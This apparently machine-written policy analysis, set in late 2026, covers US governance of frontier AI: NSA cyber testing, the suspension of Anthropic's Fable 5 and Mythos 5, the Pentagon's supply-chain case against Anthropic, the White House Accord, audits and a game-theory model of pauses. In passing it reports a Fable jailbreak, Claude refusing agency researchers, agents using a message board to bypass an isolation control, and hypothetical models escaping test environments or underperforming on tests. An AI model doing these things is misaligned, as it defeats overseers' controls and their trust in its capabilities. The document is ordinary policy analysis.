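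The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models are covered. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is consulted on the design of the process but is not listed among those consulted on designations. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability because it defends government systems and breaks into foreign ones, but for the same reason it may want to use the models it is judging. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not cause a model to be covered.

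Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting "AI model oversight", which it called government overreach. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates considerable institutional machinery, including benchmarks run by the NSA and a review period managed by the government. The exclusion of licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already had by law.

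Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the framework was due by 1 August. Leicht reports that the administration then refused to publish it. The public therefore cannot read the rules of the testing system that the published order requires, and the benchmark behind it is classified. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide what a company learns from the assessment of its own model.

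### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing an export control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models, as Page (2026) reported in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. Fable was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public with strict safeguards.

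Anthropic said the letter barred it from letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. That reading fits American export law, which generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. The company said it therefore had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality at short notice. The order may also have affected Anthropic's own labs. In the April article *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball estimated that up to half of the research staff at frontier labs are foreign nationals.

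Ball later said that officials had imposed the controls with "about 90 minutes' notice", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. It isn't clear whether the 90 minutes ran from an earlier warning to the letter, or from the letter to the deadline for taking the models offline. Ball was at a bar with Page when the letter arrived, so he presumably got the figure from someone else. Either way, Anthropic had hours at most and no chance to contest the decision before it took effect.

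Two explanations for the order have circulated. According to Page, it reportedly came after Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the White House that his team had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Ball said that the official explanation kept changing and ended up centring on SK Telecom, a South Korean company that had gained access to Anthropic's models in an expanded rollout. He considered SK Telecom a partner whose defences were worth strengthening, and he attributed the government's response to real security concern, inexperience and political motives.

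Neither explanation matches the measure very well. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, so barring foreigners would not have dealt with that problem. If SK Telecom was the worry, the department could have restricted only that company. The control did remove both risks, but only because Anthropic had to turn the models off for everyone. If the report about Jassy is right, the warning that led to the government's first shutdown of a frontier model came from a company rather than a government test.

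The suspension lasted about 18 days, until around the end of June. Leicht describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate how its classifiers made Fable refuse dangerous requests, and where they could fail. Officials eventually accepted Anthropic's account. Ball pointed to lasting harm abroad, where partners had already told him they feared Americans would turn off the models when angry.

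### GPT-5.6 and Ball's remedy

Later in June, Ball wrote that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of US companies because the government had asked it to. A request can be harder to contest than an order because the government need not give a legal basis, a reason or an end date, and a company that agrees has nothing to challenge in court. Leicht thinks labs comply with such requests partly because they fear what the administration would do if they refused, and partly because they are increasingly worried about their own models.

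Ball concluded that the voluntary framework was "de facto involuntary licensing". His main complaint was that nobody knew how to get a licence, including the officials granting them. He predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed. That prediction was too strong, since Fable came back within weeks, before any public standard had appeared. But it came back after private negotiation, which supports his point that companies could not tell in advance what would satisfy the government.

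Ball also argued that delay is expensive. Labs earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, an 18-day suspension uses up a fifth of it. Investors in data centres costing $100 billion are counting on customers around the world, and Ball warned of a market panic if they came to expect only a hundred approved American firms as customers. He thought safety would suffer as well, because developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use and abuse their models. This safety argument is weaker for misuse that does serious harm before the developer can respond, such as a jailbreak that helps someone attack a power station.

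Ball proposes that Congress require AI companies to publish their safety frameworks, as some state laws already do. Private auditors licensed by the government would check whether each lab follows its framework and how it governs AI that does AI research. The government could require large labs to be certified, or reward certified labs with some protection from lawsuits or with government contracts. Ball prefers private auditors to a government agency because they can pay technical staff more and buy computing power faster, and because foreign governments may trust them more than they trust Washington. He discloses an affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea.

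Security agencies would still test models and help labs with threats that the government understands best, such as foreign hackers, but they would not decide which models the public may use. Ball would regulate each lab as a whole, because a lab produces many models, uses the best ones internally, and may one day update a model's weights every hour. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, takes a similar approach.

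Ball accepts the criticism that auditors would be checking companies against rules the companies wrote themselves, but he answers that nobody else yet knows how to write better rules and that the auditors would learn. However, many of the promises Stelling and colleagues read in these frameworks were too vague to break. An auditor could certify that a company had kept such a promise without learning anything about whether its models were safe.

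### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes their later dispute over the contract's terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026.

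The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate what the government buys. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how much the difference between "adversary" and "any person" mattered.

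| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The California court also held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Working from the same facts, the D.C. Circuit found no connection between the FASCSA order and Anthropic's advocacy, and attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

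The government argued that Claude might be unreliable in combat. Its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had called a possible military operation a breach of its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found that fear reasonable. They held that the risk need not involve bad intent, and that courts should resolve ambiguity on national security in the government's favour. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as requiring malice, which nobody had shown.

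An army has a legitimate interest in knowing that its software will work when needed, but the evidence that Claude would fail was weaker. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of most software suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

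On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress requires. The panel had agreed that he did not follow the procedure but called the error harmless.

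Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the petition. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they see the four days between announcement and determination as a sign that the department decided first and found its reasons afterwards. They also say that no developer can promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

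A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon against Anthropic, citing the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the administration told the D.C. Circuit that the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

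Until one does, the FASCSA order stands. Mondaq notes that contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Other agencies have kept using Claude. Ball says the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has kept its own contract and reportedly respected both of Anthropic's limits. If that is right, at least one part of the department found it could work within the terms Hegseth called unacceptable.

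### What the Defense Production Act could compel

A designation stops a company from supplying the government, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 could force it to. The act lets the president require businesses to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A separate provision lets the government demand information, and President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the act to make developers report large training runs. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

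Computing power is the clearest case. Data centres already sell it, so the government could require them to serve it before other customers. Ball suggested in March that the government should do this in an emergency instead of seizing AI companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026). A lab whose cloud provider had to serve the government first might be unable to finish a training run or keep its products online.

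The government could probably also order access to a model that a lab already sells. It is less certain whether it could insist on access without the lab's usage limits. Commerce Department rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its ban on autonomous weapons is one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore the ban is a product it has never sold. The government could reply that terms of sale cover matters such as price and payment, not military operations. The government would also have to explain why it urgently needed a product it had labelled a security risk.

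The act is a poor tool for stopping a dangerous project because its priority powers are for obtaining goods and don't let the government license the training or release of models. The government could slow a lab by allocating the lab's chips to someone else, but it would have to justify that as a defence need. Export controls let the government act against Fable much more directly.

### The argument over secret tests

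Officials defend classified tests by arguing that published details would help attackers. If a published test had a model break into a particular kind of industrial controller, an adversary could infer that the NSA is worried about those controllers. If the model succeeded, attackers could copy its method from the record. Developers could also train their models to do well on published questions, or to do badly on them if a high score would bring restrictions.

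Ball objects that the secrecy covers much more than the questions. The intelligence agencies could be testing models that the public doesn't know exist against standards that nobody may disclose. He compares a society to a computer in which millions of people work in parallel to understand what each new AI capability means. He thinks a small group of officials with little AI experience will make worse decisions than the wider public, and that nobody outside the group will be able to correct them. He says he would object no matter who was president.

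Secrecy could also keep developers from knowing what to fix. Foreign nationals can't normally hold an American security clearance, so many of a lab's researchers might not be allowed to read why their model crossed the threshold.

The two sides disagree less about the test questions than about the rest of the testing process. Officials could keep the questions and detailed results secret while publishing the kinds of ability they test, what happens to a model above the threshold, how long reviews take and how many models they have designated. Publishing this information would not help someone attack a power station. The Federation of American Scientists called in a memo for independent assessment under the June order and for published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Those criteria matter commercially because a trusted partner gets a frontier model before its competitors do, and it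 is hard to see a security reason for keeping them secret.

### Whether the state and the labs restrain each other

Ball doesn't expect the government to commandeer the labs, even though it could. He argues that the state needs their models for national security and the labs need the state's goodwill, so each would harm itself by ruining the other. He adds that if AI spreads widely, every bank and university will have a reason to oppose confiscation.

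The events of 2026 support part of this. The government let Fable return after 18 days, and the former officials pointed out in their brief that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos while excluding the company that makes it. But dependence did not prevent the suspension or the designation. The government may need frontier labs in general, but it has little reason to spare a particular one when it can buy from another, as the Pentagon could in its contract dispute with Anthropic. The second half of Ball's argument is weakest when the government blocks a model before businesses can use it, which is also when the argument matters most. A bank that would defend its access to a model it uses every day won't miss one it has never had. Ball makes a related point when he warns against confining frontier models to a few approved companies.

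Leicht agrees that the government needs the labs to preserve its strategic lead and the stock market, but he argues that the labs will accept a great deal of control to keep competing. He therefore expects securitisation, in which security agencies take over decisions about a technology because they see it as a threat. States have brought powerful technologies under their control before, from tanks to supercomputers. They failed to control encryption in the 1990s because it was hard to contain, whereas frontier AI needs huge data centres that officials can easily find. A government could also use AI to police everyone else's access to chips and software.

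He also thinks security officials will win most of the arguments. They can ask whether someone will find a jailbreak or steal the weights, and a company can only answer that it would probably take a while. Classifiers satisfied them about Fable, but anyone can download an open-weight model and train it to ignore such safeguards.

In August Leicht saw control over AI policy moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. Two months later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which fits the prediction well. The retreat from 90 days of access to 30 fits it less well, because worries about innovation prevailed over security. Leicht allows for such reversals and says that something usually remains after each one. By that standard almost any outcome short of complete deregulation would confirm his view, so we can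 learn little from his claim that "it will happen" about how much control to expect.

His more useful claim is that people can still influence the form it takes. He wants power divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outsiders. The June order did poorly on the first division, because it gave the NSA the decision and Commerce only a consulting role. The courts have been an uneven check, since a judge stopped one designation but an appeals panel deferred to the defence secretary on the other. Congress has hardly been involved, but from January its committees, under Democratic control, could demand the unpublished framework and question the officials who wrote it.

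## Voluntary commitments and outside audits

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, most of what the US government can expect from the labs depends on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required the labs to make. A lab that breaks one may damage its reputation, lose customers, or prompt lawmakers to turn the promise into a legal duty.

These sanctions work only if somebody notices the failure. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report it promised, but outsiders can't easily tell how well a lab guards its model weights until someone steals them. The threat of losing customers is also a weak sanction against catastrophic risk. A firm choosing between two coding assistants gains little by picking the safer lab, since a catastrophe would hurt the firm whichever product it bought.

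### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House obtained the first large set of promises. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight commitments covered:

- testing by red teams, people inside and outside the company who attack a model to find its faults;
- sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
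- rewarding outsiders who report flaws;
- marking AI-generated audio and images;
- publishing what models can and cannot do;
- researching risks to society;
- using AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but nobody cancelled these commitments.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came out of the first promise. Sixteen months after the summit, California's SB 53 turned that voluntary promise into a legal requirement for large developers.

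### What the companies could show for 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as an advance.

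The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average is somewhat inflated. The companies scored 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many earned those points because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives their average score as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%, so the average can't be higher than about 21%, and 17% must be the correct figure. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their testing agreements with the American institute that is now CAISI. Selling AI to agencies or testifying before Congress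 did not count.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights well but keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rewards to outsiders who report problems, because people have to know about a reward for it to encourage them to report.

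A high score may not mean that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since the company may have been doing all these things before it signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's business. The White House had set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. The researchers recommend precise wording, commitments suited to each company's business, and a public progress report after about six months.

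### The Accord's four layers

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

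The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
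3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure problems are fixed.

Each layer is meant to catch what the one before it missed. If a model gets out of its test environment, the monitoring should raise an alarm, and if the alarm is broken, the internal team should discover that. If managers have told the team to concentrate on the next launch instead, an outsider might still find the fault, and directors can overrule managers who ignore it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and other regulated businesses already use this arrangement.

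The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies earlier than laws that take effect only when a company releases a model. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems, but not AI that does AI research.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

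| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

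In early December, the Accord had produced a timetable, and the first deadlines were still four weeks away. Under the timetable, the auditors would arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check. They could help write those standards, but they would later be auditing their own work.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI had published. Several of the blueprint's duties, including outside audits, could work only after other steps that it left out.

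### A test from foreign-investment law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can let a risky deal go ahead if the companies accept conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former CFIUS official recommends the same test for the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

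The official's first complaint, which is slightly too harsh, is about the wording. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a commitment. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards. But the text The Western Journal quotes also includes "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a real promise, although nobody has defined what counts as a "robust" control.

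How well the layers would work depends mostly on how much authority the people in them have. The second layer calls on companies to "empower" an internal team. The 2023 commitments used the same word about trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues found only two companies, Google and Inflection, that could show they had empowered theirs. The fourth layer does not specify what directors should do if an auditor finds a serious fault, so a committee could read the report and still allow the launch.

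Directors also come under pressure from outside the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the Accord and then resigned on 12 November during a national security scandal, as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly, Lau and colleagues report. Although the scandal had nothing to do with model safety, a safety committee that wanted to delay a model the president favored might face similar pressure.

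The Accord does poorly on verification. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor and a committee, but the company doesn't have to publish what the auditor found. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the schedule that Wang and colleagues recommend, a progress report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the signatories have not promised one.

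Monitoring has improved a little since September. The Accord does not assign a federal agency to supervise it, but officials did return after nine weeks to ask for dates. They can keep doing so as long as the president remains interested.

The Accord is not enforceable, because a company that ignores it breaks no law and pays no fine. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CFIUS can insist on strict conditions because the companies need its approval for their deal, but no company needed government approval for anything when it signed the Accord. The government can hurt a lab in other ways, as it did with Anthropic in June, but no rule connects those measures to the Accord, so a company can't predict whether a breach would lead to an export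 control or have no consequences.

### The case for starting with promises

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the fullest defence of the Accord after the signing. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it isn't "the only thing that we will ever do" but a start that "the whole industry could come to". Part of the argument for the Accord is that it can take effect faster than legislation. If the companies keep to the December timetable, they will have auditors 93 days after signing, and Congress rarely passes a contested law that quickly. A voluntary commitment can also cover companies in states that have no frontier AI law.

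A binding law can be flexible if its requirements are general, although defenders also cite flexibility as a reason to keep commitments voluntary. National Law Review argues that a law prescribing particular technical safeguards could be out of date within a year, while a general requirement to have working controls and independent tests would last longer. Illinois, for example, requires audits by law without specifying how to build a model.

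The third argument relies on a sentence near the end of the Accord: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The history of the Seoul promises makes this plausible. Companies that have already paid for auditors have less reason to resist a law that makes their competitors pay for them too, and lawmakers can copy whatever worked. But a voluntary agreement can give politicians a reason to wait. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent move away from the June order, towards a lighter approach. The sentence about codifying includes no date and no test for whether the promises have failed, so supporters and opponents of a law can both cite it.

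### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy promises, including promises no law required. A lab could not defend itself simply by saying the Accord was voluntary.

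The FTC would have more trouble with the wording. A belief about what companies "should" do is an opinion, and a company that only promised to "aim to" hold a meeting can say that it tried. The FTC could make a stronger case from the sentence in which the signatories say they are committed. Zuckerberg's explanation might also help, because he said the purpose was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology. That would make it hard for Meta to argue that customers were not supposed to rely on the promise.

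The FTC would have the strongest case against a company that made a false statement of fact. If a lab advertised a model as independently audited when the auditor had only read a policy document, the FTC could compare the claim with what the auditor did. The Accord therefore becomes easier to enforce as companies make specific claims about how they have carried it out. Their lawyers may advise them to say as little as possible for this reason, much as state laws that punish companies for breaking their own frameworks give them a reason to write vague ones.

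Even a successful FTC deception case might cost a lab little at first. For a first violation, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. Nothing made public so far connects the investigation to the Accord, and no findings appear to have come out by early December.

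FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He may not be sympathetic to labs that break their safety promises or to labs that ask for stricter rules.

### How an outside audit works

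An audit begins with a contract that sets out what the auditor will check, which standard will apply, what access the auditor will have, and who will read the report. The auditor then gathers evidence, reports any faults, and usually checks later whether the company has fixed them. In AI, the value of an audit depends heavily on the access the auditor gets.

The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates why auditors' level of access matters. An auditor who read only the evaluation plans could have confirmed that OpenAI had a control to isolate its agents. With the agents' transcripts, the auditor could also have found the message board that bypassed it. To assess whether a control would hold against a more capable model, the auditor would also need to test that model, perhaps with its safeguards off.

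An embedded evaluator has this kind of access continuously. A lab can change its models and monitoring many times between annual audits, and someone inside can notice a change before it causes harm. But evaluators who work beside a lab's staff for a year may start to share their assumptions. Bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside large banks, and they rotate those examiners partly for this reason.

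Under the Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and National Law Review adds that the text has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence. Listed companies also pay for their own financial audits, but American law requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, bars the auditor from selling the company most kinds of consulting, and has a public oversight board inspect the audit firms.

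AI auditors have even more reason to please their clients, because they have so few. Only six companies signed the Accord. If a specialist firm lost one of them as a client over a harsh report, the other five would know why. The Accord would be stronger if only the board committee could hire or dismiss the auditor. A government body could also assign auditors and charge the labs for them, but it would need to know enough to choose well.

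Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the unanswered question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. The article discloses that her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter entry requirements. That is a reason to be careful about her preferred remedy, but the gap she describes is visible in the text.

An auditor may find a serious fault and have no right to tell anyone outside the lab. The lab can reasonably remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker from the published report. It has less excuse for hiding the auditor's name, the limits on the auditor's access, or whether serious faults remain unfixed. The most useful clause in an audit contract would let the auditor publish those facts without the lab's approval.

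Evaluators also have to consider what the government may do with their work. The FTC is already investigating METR. If the agency can demand an evaluator's notes, a cautious lab might show evaluators less, unless the law requires it to show them everything.

### Pledges and audit laws

On 12 September, two weeks before the Accord, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. These pledges go further than the Accord because they involve continuing access, but the companies can withdraw them. OpenAI's pledge also depends on Anthropic's, so if Anthropic narrowed its evaluators' access, OpenAI could do the same and still claim to be matching it.

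The closest thing to this in practice is METR's review of the summer's incidents at Anthropic, which runs for an initial eight weeks on terms Anthropic chose.

Illinois has gone furthest in law. SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent audits, and they can't opt out when this becomes inconvenient. However, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a developer would probably worry more about a public lawsuit by the attorney general.

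Two California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This resembles Dean Ball's proposal and would appeal to labs for the same reason. The private bodies would also have a reason to compete for business by being lenient, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw its approval from those that are.

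The 2025 version of AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors for misconduct. This comes closest to answering Desai's question. Neither bill would require labs to be audited, so both would work best alongside a duty like Illinois's.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan, the bill's co-author, told CNN that it "doesn't work on the voluntary system", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

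### The Senate bill blocked on 29 September

On the day Trump and the companies signed the Accord, a Republican objection blocked a Senate bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The bill was probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, Warner had introduced with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. Two days later Warner was promising to keep pushing for it, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

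Talks on a bipartisan bill were also going badly. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election.

Warner's bill does not appear to have advanced by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and he or a colleague would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the committees, but it is not settled which committee would handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

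Getting enough votes is a harder problem. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require under current rules. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

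## Agreements between rival companies to slow down

With a presidential veto likely, a slowdown in the next two years would probably have to begin with the companies. Some of them say they would accept one if their rivals did too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, asked all labs to pause training runs for six months. No lab did, though tens of thousands of people signed the institute's letter.

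### The pause as a game

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each choose to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. Company A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the labs in July.

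Now suppose the companies agree to pause, and an inspector has probability p of catching a company that secretly races and imposes a penalty F if it does. Cheating on a rival that keeps its promise is then worth 4 − pF on average, while keeping the promise is worth 3. The pause is stable only if pF is greater than 1. If p is 0.5, F must exceed 2. If p is 0.1, F must exceed 10, which is two and a half times the best result in the game.

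False accusations raise the required penalty further. An inspector who watches electricity use, for example, might mistake ordinary customer traffic for a hidden training run. If the inspector wrongly punishes an honest company with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, the penalty must exceed 4 instead of 2.

In the model, each company chooses only once. Real companies choose again every month, which can help sustain a pause. If a company would respond to cheating by racing from then on, the loss of future cooperation may be enough to deter its rival. Suppose detection is perfect and a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now. Pausing is then stable if 3/(1 − d) is at least 4 + d/(1 − d), which is true when d is at least one third. But this assumes that the cheated company can catch up. If a few months of secret recursive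 self-improvement gave the cheat a permanent lead, the other company could no longer punish it by racing.

The model also covers only two companies, but a third lab can ruin a pause that both of them keep. The payoffs leave out harm to the public and the chance that racing ends badly for the racer. A chief executive who saw a serious risk of catastrophe might rate a lone win at 2 rather than 4, and would then prefer to pause as long as the other company did. Whether a company would pause therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks its own work is, and Felstead points out that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors.

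### What the companies stopped in 2026

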